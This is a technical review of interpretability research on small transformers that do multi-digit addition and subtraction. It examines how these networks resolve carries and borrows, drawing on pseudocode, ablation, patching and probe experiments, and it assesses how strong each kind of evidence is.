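After 20,000 training batches, the loss on five-digit addition was 0.0083 with one layer and 0.0000027 with two. For ten digits, it was 0.041 with one layer and 0.000094 with two. The two-layer, five-digit network that Quirke and colleagues analysed in most detail was trained for 30,000 batches and reached a loss of about $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$. It uses 19 heads, counting each head separately at each position, only four more than the one-layer network. The number of MLP nodes rises more, from 6 to 15.

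None of the changes tried with a single layer, such as extra heads or tokens, came close to reducing the loss significantly. Two layers with two heads each also failed. The smallest model that succeeded had two layers with three heads each.

This is the smallest shape that worked in one search with one training method, but it has not been proven to be the minimum. Kruthoff's two-layer networks have only two heads per layer, although their sums are shorter and they have no causal mask. Still, having too few heads is a plausible reason for the failure. At the equals sign, the network must use information from all five columns. If two first-layer heads each attend to one column, earlier positions would have to handle the other three.

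### Training on rare cases

The training data also mattered. Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of it with columns that sum to 9. They did not change the other columns in these questions, so some runs of 9s receive a carry from the right and others don't. The network needs examples of both, because they look the same until the column that determines whether there is a carry.

The effect on the longest cascades is large. The figures below are for a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all the remaining columns. They are calculated assuming that each column in an altered question had a 50% chance of being changed and that training lasted for 30,000 batches of 64 questions.

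| | Random questions | Enriched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five digits, share of questions | 0.0045% | 1.2% |
| Five digits, expected number in training | 86 | 24,000 |
| Ten digits, share of questions | 0.000000045% | 0.06% |
| Ten digits, expected number in training | 0.0009 | 1,200 |

Enrichment can't explain the improvement by itself, because the one-layer networks had it too, and still more hard examples only made them learn faster. In Quirke and Barez's enriched data, questions that needed the use of sum-is-nine made up 6% of the total. (The 6% probably refers to answer digits, since about 17% of random five-digit questions need that step somewhere.)

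The enriched data also makes the final training loss better evidence. If a network ignored the units column whenever the other four columns each summed to 9, its uncertainty about $A_5$ alone would, under the same assumptions, give it an average loss of about 0.005, some 200,000 times the loss the two-layer network reached.

### The pseudocode, position by position

The question 55555+44446=100001 is a good test because every column except the units sums to 9. In this network's format, the answer comes directly after the equals sign. Positions start at 0, so the second number occupies positions 6 to 10 and the equals sign is at position 11. The heads in each layer are numbered 0, 1 and 2.

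Quirke and colleagues' pseudocode names the intermediate values differently, for example D1.C2 for $SV_1$ and D3.C4 for $SV_3$. The steps below restate it in the current notation, where ST is a column's three-way carry status, SV is the true carry out of the column, and TriAdd replaces an undecided status with the one to its right.

| Position | Token there | First-layer heads | Calculation | Result |
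|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $D'_2 = 4$ | 1 | $ST_2$ | U |
| 9 | $D'_1 = 4$ | 1 | $ST_1$ | U |
| 10 | $D'_0 = 6$ | 1 | $SV_1 = \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_1, ST_0)$ | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 |
| 11 | = | 1 | $SV_3 = \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_3, \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_2, SV_1))$ | 1 |
| 11 | = | 2 | $ST_4$, then $SV_4 = \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_4, SV_3)$ | $A_5 = 1$ |
| 12 | $A_5 = 1$ | 0 and 2; 1 | $SA_4 + SV_3 = 9 + 1$ | $A_4 = 0$ |
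| 13 | $A_4 = 0$ | 0 and 2; 1 | $SA_3 + SV_2 = 9 + 1$ | $A_3 = 0$ |
| 14 | $A_3 = 0$ | 0 and 2; 1 | $SA_2 + SV_1 = 9 + 1$ | $A_2 = 0$ |
| 15 | $A_2 = 0$ | 0 and 2; 1 | $SA_1 + SC_0 = 9 + 1$ | $A_1 = 0$ |
| 16 | $A_1 = 0$ | 0 and 2 | $SA_0 = 1$ | $A_0 = 1$ |

The network does nothing useful before position 8. At positions 8 and 9, it classifies the hundreds and tens columns as undecided. The 6 at position 10 resolves both columns, because 5+6 produces a carry and no column to its left can block it. At the equals sign, the network combines this result with the statuses of the two highest columns, which are also undecided, so $SV_4$ is 1 and the answer starts with 1.

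From position 12 on, the two-layer model works similarly to the one-layer network. Heads 0 and 2 together supply the digit sum for the next answer digit, and head 1 attends to the column to the right of that digit for the carry. The last two digits do not depend on the early positions.

Other five-digit networks have a plus sign before the answer's digits. The question keeps the same position numbers, but the answer's digits move one place to the right, so the network predicts $A_5$ at position 12 instead of 11. The earlier version of the paper is confusing because its text places the prediction of $A_5$ at position 11, while its main table of nodes describes a network with the plus sign. A reader who compares the tables without checking the format will match the nodes for $A_4$ in one network with those for $A_5$ in the other.

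### Where the merging must happen

The pseudocode is correct as arithmetic, but a two-layer transformer can't carry out all of its steps at the positions given in the table. At position 10, the pseudocode merges the tens status from position 9 with the units status. Only a second-layer head can bring the tens status to position 10, so the merged value would exist only after the second layer. The pseudocode then uses that value at positions 11 to 14, but moving it there would require a third layer.

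A simpler arrangement avoids the problem. The first layer computes only single-column statuses at positions 8, 9 and 10. Each answer position works out the status of the next column to the right for itself, and its second-layer heads collect the statuses of any columns further right. The merging then takes place separately at each answer position, in the second layer:

| Digit | Predicted at position | Statuses found there | Statuses fetched from earlier positions |
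|---|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | 11 | $ST_4, ST_3$ | $ST_2, ST_1, ST_0$ |
| $A_4$ | 12 | $ST_3$ | $ST_2, ST_1, ST_0$ |
| $A_3$ | 13 | $ST_2$ | $ST_1, ST_0$ |
| $A_2$ | 14 | $ST_1$ | $ST_0$ |
| $A_1$ | 15 | $ST_0$ | none |
| $A_0$ | 16 | none | none |

This arrangement predicts which answer digits should be wrong when a researcher disables each early head. Losing $ST_2$ from position 8 should cause errors in $A_5$ and $A_4$ only. Losing $ST_1$ from position 9 should cause errors in $A_5$, $A_4$ and $A_3$, and losing $ST_0$ from position 10 should cause errors in all of those and $A_2$. Quirke and colleagues report exactly these digits for each head. If position 10 merged the tens status from position 9 with its own, disabling the head at position 9 should also cause errors in $A_2$, but they report no such effect. Their patching experiments also found that the head at position 10 responds to the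 units digits, which is consistent with it computing $ST_0$ alone.

Their list of nodes has a related gap. The heads they name for the five-digit network add up to 19, its reported total, and all of them are in the first layer. Without second-layer heads, though, nothing computed at positions 8 to 10 could affect the answer. The list most likely omits them because several fetch the same statuses, so disabling one at a time does little harm. The node table for the network with the plus sign does include second-layer heads. One helps predict $A_5$ and another helps predict $A_4$, $A_3$ and $A_2$. None appears for $A_1$ or $A_0$, the two digits that need nothing from earlier positions.

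How the second layer merges the statuses is less clear. Quirke and colleagues suggest that an MLP stores TriAdd as a table of nine cases, one for each pair of statuses. To produce $A_5$ in one step, the MLP would have to handle up to $3^4 \times 2 = 162$ combinations, since four columns have three possible statuses and the units have two. Alternatively, a second-layer head could do some of the merging by attending most strongly to the highest column that isn't undecided.

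### The carry that the network computes twice

Quirke and colleagues single out position 14 as an interesting case. To produce $A_2$, the network needs $SV_1$, the carry out of the tens, which it already has from position 10 according to the pseudocode. Activation patching showed that the head at position 14 instead recomputes this carry from the two tens digits. The network relies on the value from position 10 only when the two results differ.

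The recomputed value and the information from position 10 can disagree only when the tens digits sum to 9 and a carry arrives from the units. This happens in 4.5% of random questions, as in 55555+44446=100001. Here the recomputed value suggests no carry, but the information from position 10 overrides it, and $A_2$ becomes 0 instead of 9. In 55575+44446=100021, the tens digits sum to 11 and already produce a carry, so position 10 makes no difference.

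The researchers interpret this as a result of the order in which the network learned. On their account, it first learned to get the carry from the neighbouring column, which was enough for about 90% accuracy. It later learned to use extra information at position 10 as a correction, while keeping the older method.

The order is plausible, since the one-layer network also learned digit sums before carries. Quirke and Barez predicted roughly this order from the frequency of each subtask. They estimated that learning base add would cut the loss by 50% and learning to use sum-is-nine by 5%. The order is similar for multiplication. Satariyan and colleagues cite earlier work on small transformers in which the part of the loss linked to multi-digit carries settled last.

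But the behaviour at position 14 can also be explained without the network's training history. TriAdd uses a column's own carry unless that column is undecided, in which case it uses the carry from the column to its right. Patching would have the same effect on a network that learned this whole rule at once. Positions 12 and 13 also seem to recompute information about the neighbouring column and use earlier information for the columns beyond it. Recomputing may even be the easiest option in a two-layer network, because the first-layer heads at position 14 have direct access to the tens digits. Repeating the patching experiment at several points during training could separate the two explanations by showing whether position 14 initially worked without position 10.

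The order in which a network learns also depends on the task. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers to add four three-digit numbers. These networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. This seems to be because a single input digit gives no information about a lower answer digit until the network knows something about the carry out of that digit's column. When the researchers stopped training the network on the thousands digit, its error rate on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing. In this task, the networks learned about a column's carry before its digit sum, the reverse of the order in Quirke and Barez's loss curves.

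### Three clusters for three statuses

The idea of a three-way status came largely from principal component analysis. Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual heads in the five-digit network and coloured each question's point by the status of the relevant column. For nine heads, the points formed clear groups that matched the statuses. Seven of these heads had three groups, including the heads at positions 8 and 9, both carry heads at the equals sign, and the carry heads at positions 12, 13 and 14.

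The other two heads, at positions 10 and 15, gave only two groups. Both deal with the units, where a sum of 9 counts as status 0, so arithmetically, two groups are expected and these exceptions support the account of the network. The researchers instead treat the result as ambiguous and say that small changes to the pseudocode would accommodate either two or three states.

Kruthoff's plots provide some independent support. His three-layer networks, like his two-layer ones, treat a sum of 9 as a special case after the first layer. He trained them on different data and wasn't looking for a three-way status.

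If a head's attention doesn't depend on the digits, it can only add one contribution from each digit, as in the one-layer network, so the clusters can't mean that it computes the status on its own. The points in each group must then be spread out, and the MLP has to complete the sorting. The apparent width of the gaps between groups also depends on which digit pairs the researchers plotted.

### From experiments to pseudocode

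The pseudocode was the third attempt. The first hypothesis kept the one-layer subtasks and extended the carry rule to every distance, so that the carry into column 3, for example, was

$$SC_2 \lor (MS9_2 \land SC_1) \lor (MS9_2 \land MS9_1 \land SC_0).$$

The formula for $A_5$ needs five such terms. Quirke and colleagues judged that the network had too few active nodes at positions 8 to 11 to compute them all, so they dropped the idea.

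Under the second, more compact hypothesis, the network would have computed every answer digit by position 11. Experiments contradicted this, because the network still computed digit sums at positions 11 to 16, one answer digit at a time. The researchers suggest that training stops improving a method once the loss is low, and that nothing rewards the network for computing $A_3$ before it has to output it. The architecture is also an obstacle, because position 12 cannot use any carry that the network resolves in the second layer at position 11.

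For the third attempt, the researchers built the pseudocode from several kinds of experiment. Ablating whole positions and then single nodes showed when the network did its calculations and which digits each node affected. Attention patterns showed which columns each head could use, and the cluster plots suggested how many states its output had. The MLPs were harder to study because the researchers had no comparable way to inspect their outputs. Where ablation showed that both a head and the MLP at its position were necessary, the pseudocode attributes the calculation to the two together.

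The pseudocode's error-free run on a million additions supports its arithmetic but is very little evidence of how the network works. The formulas of the first hypothesis are also correct for every five-digit question, so they would have passed the same test, although the researchers had already rejected them as a description of what the network does. Even the misplaced merge at position 10 does not affect a program's answers, since a program can use a stored value at any time.

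The ablations and cluster plots also cannot independently check the pseudocode, because the researchers wrote it to fit them. Evidence that the pseudocode describes the network has to come from testing its predictions about interventions that the researchers did not use to write it.

### A six-digit network with a different layout

Quirke and colleagues also mapped a two-layer, three-head network that adds six-digit numbers and writes a plus sign before the answer. It predicts the first digit, $A_6$, at position 14. All the heads in the map are in the first layer.

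| Position | Token there | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $D'_1$ | $ST_2$ | $ST_1$ | | $D'_0$ |
| 12 | $D'_0$ | $ST_3$ | | | = |
| 13 | = | $ST_1$ | $ST_0$ | | + |
| 14 | + | $ST_4$ | | $ST_5$ | $A_6$ |
| 15 | $A_6$ | $SC_4$ | $SA_5$ (shared) | $SA_5$ (shared) | $A_5$ |
| 16 | $A_5$ | $SC_3$ | $SA_4$ (shared) | $SA_4$ (shared) | $A_4$ |
| 17 | $A_4$ | $SC_2$ | $SA_3$ (shared) | $SA_3$ (shared) | $A_3$ |
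| 18 | $A_3$ | $SC_1$ | $SA_2$ (shared) | $SA_2$ (shared) | $A_2$ |
| 19 | $A_2$ | $SC_0$ | $SA_1$ (shared) | $SA_1$ (shared) | $A_1$ |
| 20 | $A_1$ | | $SA_0$ (shared) | $SA_0$ (shared) | $A_0$ |

The second half of the schedule is regular, but the first half has no obvious order. The network could compute $ST_5$ as early as position 7, where the second number begins, but it does so at the last possible position. It also computes $ST_1$ twice. A tidier schedule would have no advantage in this task, because the order of the statuses matters only when TriAdd combines them, and each status only has to be ready by position 14.

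This differs slightly from the researchers' description, which requires every column's status before the equals sign. Four of the seven ST nodes in the map are at the equals sign or the plus sign, so in this format the requirement should be that the statuses come no later than the prediction of $A_6$.

Like the carry head at position 14 of the five-digit network, the redundant SC nodes at positions 15 to 19 attend again to the column to the right. This step is optional, since another six-digit network omits it for $A_2$ alone. That network has no carry node at the position that predicts $A_2$ and relies entirely on the earlier carry information for that digit. It also uses one head for each digit sum, whereas the five-digit network uses two.

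## How well the cascade circuit is confirmed across trained models

The maps of the five-digit and six-digit networks have different layouts but contain the same subtasks. To find out how widely this holds, Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models: 16 on addition alone, 7 on subtraction alone, and 23 on both. They searched the accurate models for the subtasks and ran more detailed causal tests on four of them.

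### Which models are accurate

The researchers' threshold is fewer than 10 wrong answers in a million questions. They report that 29 models meet it. Their tables give the same total if a mixed model has to meet the threshold on addition and subtraction separately: 13 addition models, 2 subtraction models and 14 mixed models.

The table shows failures per million. For mixed models, the first number is for addition and the second for subtraction.

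| Digits | Addition only | Subtraction only | Mixed, trained from scratch | Mixed, started from an addition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0; 0 | 3,689 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 52 |
| 6 | 2; 0; 0; 0 | 2; 3,889 | 1 / 0 | six models, at worst 3 / 5 |
| 7 | 0 | | 2 / 6 | 4 / 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1; 487 | 0 / 7 | 50 / 1,196 |
| 9 | 0 | | 1 / 33 | 1 / 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 6,672 | 2 / 295 | 6 / 7 |
| 11 | 2 | | 0 / 13 | 11,066 / 1,120 |
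| 12 | 3 | 2,175 | 2 / 10 | |
| 13 | 1 | | 399 / 4,164 | |
| 14 | 199 | | | |
| 15 | 10 | | | |

It leaves out the one-layer network and two mixed models whose weights the researchers kept resetting during training.

Addition models meet the 99.999% accuracy threshold at every length up to 13 digits. The 15-digit model misses it by one question, and the 95% interval for its true failure rate is about 5 to 17 per million, so it may be no worse than some models that passed. Mixed models meet the threshold only up to 10 digits, and subtraction models only in one run each at 6 and 8 digits. The paper's conclusion gives the threshold as 99.99%, but 34 models in the tables exceed that. The count of 29 models corresponds to 99.999%.

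The random starting weights can make a large difference to accuracy. Of two six-digit subtraction models trained equally long from different seeds, one failed on 2 questions per million and the other on 3,889. Quirke and colleagues conclude that addition is the least sensitive to the seed, although they trained only one addition model for most digit lengths.

These accuracies are weak evidence about the longest cascades. If the test questions were random, as the one-layer network's failure rate suggests, only about 3 in a million 13-digit questions had a carry that passes through six or more columns. A model could get all of them wrong and still meet the accuracy threshold. As with five digits, the loss on the enriched training data is better evidence. If each column in an altered question had an even chance of being changed, about 2.6% of the training questions had a carry that long. A model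 that couldn't resolve them would have a loss thousands of times higher than the 13-digit model's $6.3 \times 10^{-8}$.

### Searching for the subtasks

The researchers defined each subtask in a form that a program could check. Each definition lists the digits a node should attend to (with an attention weight above 1%), the answer digit it should affect, the kind of question the model should get wrong without it, and the pattern its outputs should form in a PCA plot. The program then checks whether the nodes it finds are in suitable positions for the algorithm. For example, every column needs a node for its three-way carry status (ST) before the model writes the first answer digit.

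All 27 accurate addition and mixed models contain the same required subtasks. Quirke and colleagues are highly confident in this finding, more so than in any of their other results. But it is narrower than a claim that the models run the algorithm, because any accurate adder must contain some of what the program looks for. A model that writes the highest digit first has to use every column before it writes anything, so some node must collect information from each digit pair, and removing that information must cause errors.

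A model that compared a weighted total of the lower columns with a threshold, instead of giving each column a carry status, could pass many of the same checks. It would still have nodes that attend to each digit pair and affect the expected answer digits. It might also pass the PCA check. If a node's output increased with the sum of its two digits, the points for sums of 9 would lie between those for smaller and larger sums, and colouring them by carry status would show three groups.

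Finding the subtasks in a model also doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. In the 2025 version of the paper, Quirke and colleagues reported the same core algorithm in all 15 two-layer addition models, including the 14-digit model with 199 failures per million. That model may perform every subtask but some of them imprecisely, in which case a list of its subtasks can't explain its errors.

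Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They describe two approaches. One finds the important parts of a network and then interprets them. The other, which the search for addition subtasks uses, starts with an algorithm and then looks for parts that could implement it. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For each of two XOR algorithms, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate values would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect match for one didn't rule out the other.

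Addition may allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found fewer matches when a network had to learn several functions at once, and an adder has to get every digit of the answer right. The search for addition subtasks also uses whole heads and MLP layers at particular positions, which gives far fewer possible matches than arbitrary groups of neurons. These are reasons to expect fewer false matches, but they don't show how many remain.

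Running the same search for a rival algorithm would help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives, because common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. For the same reason, an untrained adder would be a useful comparison. Quirke's *VerifiedArithmetic* makes the materials for such tests public. It provides the trained models with maps of their nodes, and Quirke describes the maps as facts about "hypothesised algorithm features".

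### Keeping only the mapped nodes

Another test is whether the nodes on a map are enough to do addition. In a five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 mapped nodes and ablated the other 104. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, or 62% under a harsher form of ablation. When they kept random sets of 48 nodes instead, it retained 0%.

The 152 nodes are the six heads and two MLP layers at each of 19 token positions. At least 52 of them can't affect any answer digit. These are the second-layer nodes at the 11 positions before the equals sign, because no later layer can use their output, and all eight nodes at the final digit, because there is nothing left to predict. The map therefore picks out 48 of at most 100 nodes that could matter.

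The comparison with random sets is easy to pass. If addition needed only ten particular nodes, a random set of 48 would have about one chance in 200,000 of including them all. Almost any list of important nodes would do better, even if it assigned every node the wrong subtask, so the test supports the choice of nodes but not their assigned subtasks.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows another weakness of comparisons with randomly chosen components. When a small language model answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that they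 carried information about the particular question.

This also makes the drop from 0.94 to 0.62 hard to interpret. The unmapped nodes affect the output, but this may be because they carry information about the digits or because later parts of the model depend on a constant signal from them. Even the 6% loss is large for a model that normally makes almost no errors. One known cause of gaps in such maps is ablating nodes one at a time, which misses nodes that share a function. The same test showed this problem more clearly for subtraction in the mixed models.

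### Swapping the deciding carry

The strongest evidence for the algorithm comes from patching experiments on four models: the 6-digit and 8-digit adders and a mixed model of each length. The experiments concern the resolved carry (SV), the true carry out of a column.

The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't sum to 9. In 555+448=1003, the tens and hundreds both sum to 9, so the units determine the thousands digit $A_3$. Changing the 8 to a 4 gives 555+444=0999. If a node outputs the resolved carry at the position that predicts $A_3$, copying its output from the first question into the second should change $A_3$ from 0 to 1 without changing the other digits.

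In the four models, swapping only the deciding carry flipped only the affected digit. The researchers also used matched controls. In the mixed models, for example, they copied values from questions with the same deciding carry, which should leave the answer unchanged.

These tests are stricter than the earlier ablations because the two questions can have identical digits in all the columns next to the affected one. A model that used only a fixed number of neighbouring columns wouldn't respond correctly to a change further away. Unlike the clusters for ST, these results are therefore evidence that the models use SV.

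Quirke and colleagues then examined the combiner, the late MLP that merges the digit sum with the carry. They varied its carry input gradually between the value for no carry, $h_0$, and the value for a carry, $h_1$:

$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_0 + \alpha\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In addition models with 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits and in the mixed models, the combiner behaved as a step function, switching from one digit to the next instead of blending them. This is expected if the combiner treats the carry as a yes-or-no value, but a model that compared a weighted total with a threshold would also produce a step. The written digit alone would be poor evidence because the model must output a single token, so its output has to switch somewhere. A sharp change in the scores that determine the token is more informative.

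Path patching showed that several specific connections into the combiner pass on the deciding carry at once, so no single node is necessary. Ablating one node usually does little harm, while ablating all the nodes of the same kind breaks the answer. The gap between these effects grows as the number of digits increases from 5 to 13, so the redundancy isn't just spare capacity in models with an easy task.

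Some first-layer heads still matter individually, such as the one that reads the units digits in the five-digit network. The redundancy is in the later step that delivers the carry.

With this much redundancy, sets of nodes other than the one in the map may also be sufficient. Yavuz found such alternatives in language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Patching all 12 changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

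### When the model resolves each carry

Quirke and colleagues' later measurements don't support their account of when the model resolves carries. Their diagram of the algorithm shows the model resolving every carry by the equals sign, and the 2025 version similarly describes it as finding the carries for all the answer digits while it works out the first digit.

In models trained on 5- to 8-digit addition, linear probes detected the resolved carry only at the answer read, the point in the second layer where the model uses the carry to produce an answer digit. The carry lagged by two tokens in the 5-digit and 6-digit models and by three in the 8-digit model. The researchers call this "lazy propagation".

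The later schedule also fits the limits of a two-layer network, in which the model has to combine the column statuses separately at each answer position. If the model follows this schedule, the diagram would correctly show what information the model has gathered before it writes the answer, but would show the wrong time for turning that information into carries.

Patching experiments by Satariyan and colleagues suggest that their multiplication network also computes carries close to where it uses them. At the position that predicts the thousands digit, swapping the carry after the first or second layer had little effect, but swapping it after the third layer changed the digit as expected in 46% of cases, and after the fourth in 67%.

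The probes alone can't show when the carry first exists. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a counterexample from a transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, the object vectors influenced the model's count, although probes could barely recover the count from them. In the final layers, probes recovered the count accurately, but changing the object vectors had little effect. A model that adds might likewise represent a carry at the equals sign in a form that a linear probe can't recover. The lag could then grow partly because the carry is harder to decode in larger models. Patching the equals-sign position and checking which later digits change would be a more direct test.

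### Values that a model represents but doesn't use

A probe can also succeed on a value that plays no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear example with a different arithmetic task. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find digit $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is also 15. The formula suggests a step-by-step method that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder after dividing by $B$.

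The networks were 99.83% accurate on new combinations of numbers and bases, but probes gave only limited evidence that they used the method. After training, probes at the token for $D$ recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 means perfect prediction. However, probes could recover much of this information before training, in some cases almost as well, because the random weights had mixed the inputs in ways that made the values easy to read.

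Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions received from the $D$ token. They replaced the keys and values that these positions read there with those from another question. If the answer positions read the quotient, changing any of the three inputs should have changed the answer. When the other question differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to the other question's answer. The answer positions therefore took only $D$ from the $D$ token, although the quotient was also present there.

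Darade and Thorat's result rules out one route for the intermediate values, but they don't conclude that the networks never use the formula. The networks might still carry out the division at the answer positions, a part of the computation that the researchers did not analyze.

Transformers trained on bracket sequences show a similar gap between the information probes can read and the information the network uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to choose the right closing bracket. Probes could read how deeply nested each bracket was, but removing that information from the residual stream had little effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. Sharma and colleagues caution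 that the gap may be smaller in tasks that require a network to combine several values, and addition is one of these.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary least-squares probes tend to find directions along which a network's activity hardly varies. These probes can predict a value accurately even though changing the activity along those directions has no effect on the output. Penalising large probe weights, with the penalty's strength chosen by its effect in interventions, gave directions that the network did use. The same difficulty can arise with carries. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), interventions on a learned carry subspace did not support a simple causal account of how a language model carries, although this doesn't show that the model lacks carry information.

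For the small adders, patching supports the claims that nodes deliver the resolved carry and that the combiner uses it. The claims about when the carry appears and where it comes from depend much more on probes. Probe results are particularly hard to interpret at the equals sign, because that position can attend to the whole question and a probe there might recover many sums and carries that no later position reads.

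### What varies between models

The accurate models share the required subtasks but implement them differently.

| What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Which head performs a subtask, and whether two heads share it | The subtask is present at a suitable position |
| How many nodes deliver the same carry | Ablating the whole group does much more harm than ablating one node |
| Whether the model also computes make carry (SC), which ST makes redundant | ST is present |
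| The shape of the clusters in PCA plots | The clusters match the three carry statuses |
| How many tokens pass before the resolved carry appears | It appears where the model produces the answer digit |

Adders for longer numbers also use more nodes. The five-digit adder trained longest uses 22 heads and the 13-digit adder uses 66, counting a head separately at each position.

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the evidence. The detailed patching covers only four models, and the claim about the remaining accurate models depends on the automated search and ablations. The maps become less detailed as the models grow, and the sufficiency tests used one seed for each model. They show that the carry reaches the combiner, but not that any single head selects the column that determines that carry.

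At 10 to 13 digits, the probes do not reliably separate carries from non-carries. The researchers suggest that these models use a place-value code, in which each column's signal has a different strength, and that the weakest signals become hard to detect as more columns share the same range. They consider this consistent with the same algorithm.

A simple version of such a code would also explain why no head appears to select the deciding column. Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if column $i$ has status 1, $-1$ if it has status 0, and 0 if it is undecided. Then compute

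$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} 2^i\, t_i.$$

Each weight is larger than all the lower weights combined, so the highest decided column determines the sign of the weighted sum, and no head has to locate that column. The weighted sum is positive exactly when the highest column sends out a carry. For 555+448, the statuses from left to right are U, U and 1, and the weighted sum is $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$. For 555+443, the units digits add to 8, so their status is 0 and the weighted sum is $-1$. A step function then turns the sign into a carry.

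With 5 columns, the sum ranges from $-31$ to 31. With 13, it ranges from $-8{,}191$ to 8,191, but a carry that depends on the units still changes it only from $-1$ to 1. This small difference would be harder to detect with a probe when there are more columns, as the researchers observed.

The same reasoning is an argument for three-way statuses over a weighted total of the digits themselves. The weights in such a total grow tenfold with each column, so 13 digits would require a precision of about one part in $10^{13}$. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use hold only about seven significant digits. That is comfortably enough for a single sum of statuses but not for a single sum of digits, although a network could get around the limit by processing the columns in blocks.

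Neither the step function nor the probe results prove that the models compute this sum. If one second-layer head computed it through its attention weights, it would have to give each column's status more attention than the statuses of all lower columns combined. Researchers could check this in the released models.

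## Reuse of the addition circuit for subtraction

Half of the 46 networks that Quirke and colleagues trained had to learn both addition and subtraction. Both operations combine the two digits in a column, then change the result by 1 if there is a carry or borrow from the columns to the right. Subtraction is more complicated because the answer can be negative, and the network has to write the sign before any of the digits.

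### Differences and borrows

Digit difference (MD) is the counterpart of base add:

$$MD_n = (D_n - D'_n) \bmod 10.$$

Reverse difference (ND) subtracts the digits the other way round, which is what a negative answer needs:

$$ND_n = (D'_n - D_n) \bmod 10.$$

For the digits 5 and 9, MD is 6 and ND is 4. The paper's glossary gives the MD formula for both, but negative answers are correct only if the ND formula reverses the order of the two digits.

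The borrow status (MB) has three values, like the carry status ST:

$$MB_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n < D'_n,\\ 0 & \text{if } D_n > D'_n,\\ U & \text{if } D_n = D'_n.\end{cases}$$

A column with status 1 always borrows from the column to its left, and a column with status 0 never does. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right borrows from it. Equal digits in the units column have status 0, because there is no column to the right. TriAdd combines these statuses exactly as it combines carry statuses, which gives the resolved borrow (MV), the true borrow out of each column.

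If the answer is positive or zero, its digits are

$$A_n = (MD_n - MV_{n-1}) \bmod 10.$$

Here is the calculation for 325−129=+196, leaving out the leading zero that the networks write after the sign:

| Column | Digits | MD | MB | Incoming borrow | MV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5, 9 | 6 | 1 | none | 1 | 6 |
| 1 (tens) | 2, 2 | 0 | U | 1 | 1 | (0−1) mod 10 = 9 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2−1 = 1 |

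The borrow out of the highest column is 0, so the first number is at least as large as the second and the sign is plus.

In 325−329=−004, the hundreds digits are equal too. The borrow from the units now passes through both higher columns, and the top borrow is 1. This makes the sign minus. It also means that MD would give the wrong digits: 996, which is 1000−4. The network has to subtract the first number from the second instead, using ND:

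| Column | Digits | MB | MV | ND | Reverse borrow coming in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | none | 4 |
| 1 (tens) | 2, 2 | U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 3, 3 | U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reverse borrow is the borrow in 329−325. It requires no new comparison of digits, because swapping the two numbers swaps statuses 1 and 0. A tie in the units is again the exception, because it must have status 0 in both directions. Without this exception, 120−320 would give −190 instead of −200.

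So the top borrow determines both the sign and the choice between MD and ND, and every later digit depends on that choice. For example, 10009−10000 is +00009, but 10009−20000 is −09991. The top borrow can depend on the units column. This happens in one in 10,000 random five-digit questions, as often as the first digit of a sum depends on the units.

### Subtracting with an unchanged adder

Subtraction doesn't strictly need its own circuit. If one replaces each digit $d$ of the second number with $9-d$, then

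$$D_n + (9 - D'_n) \ge 10 \iff D_n > D'_n,$$

and the sum is exactly 9 when the digits are equal. A carry status of 1 in the new sum therefore corresponds to a borrow status of 0, and vice versa, while U stays U. For 325−129, the new sum is 325+870=1195. Adding 1 gives 1196, and removing the leading 1 leaves 196. For 325−329, the same steps give 996 with no leading 1, which indicates a negative answer.

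Hardware designers subtract with an adding circuit by changing how it represents the second number's digits. A network could do the same when the operator is a minus sign, at least for positive answers. It would then use the same signal for "no borrow" in subtraction as for "carry" in addition.

### Moving an adder into a larger network

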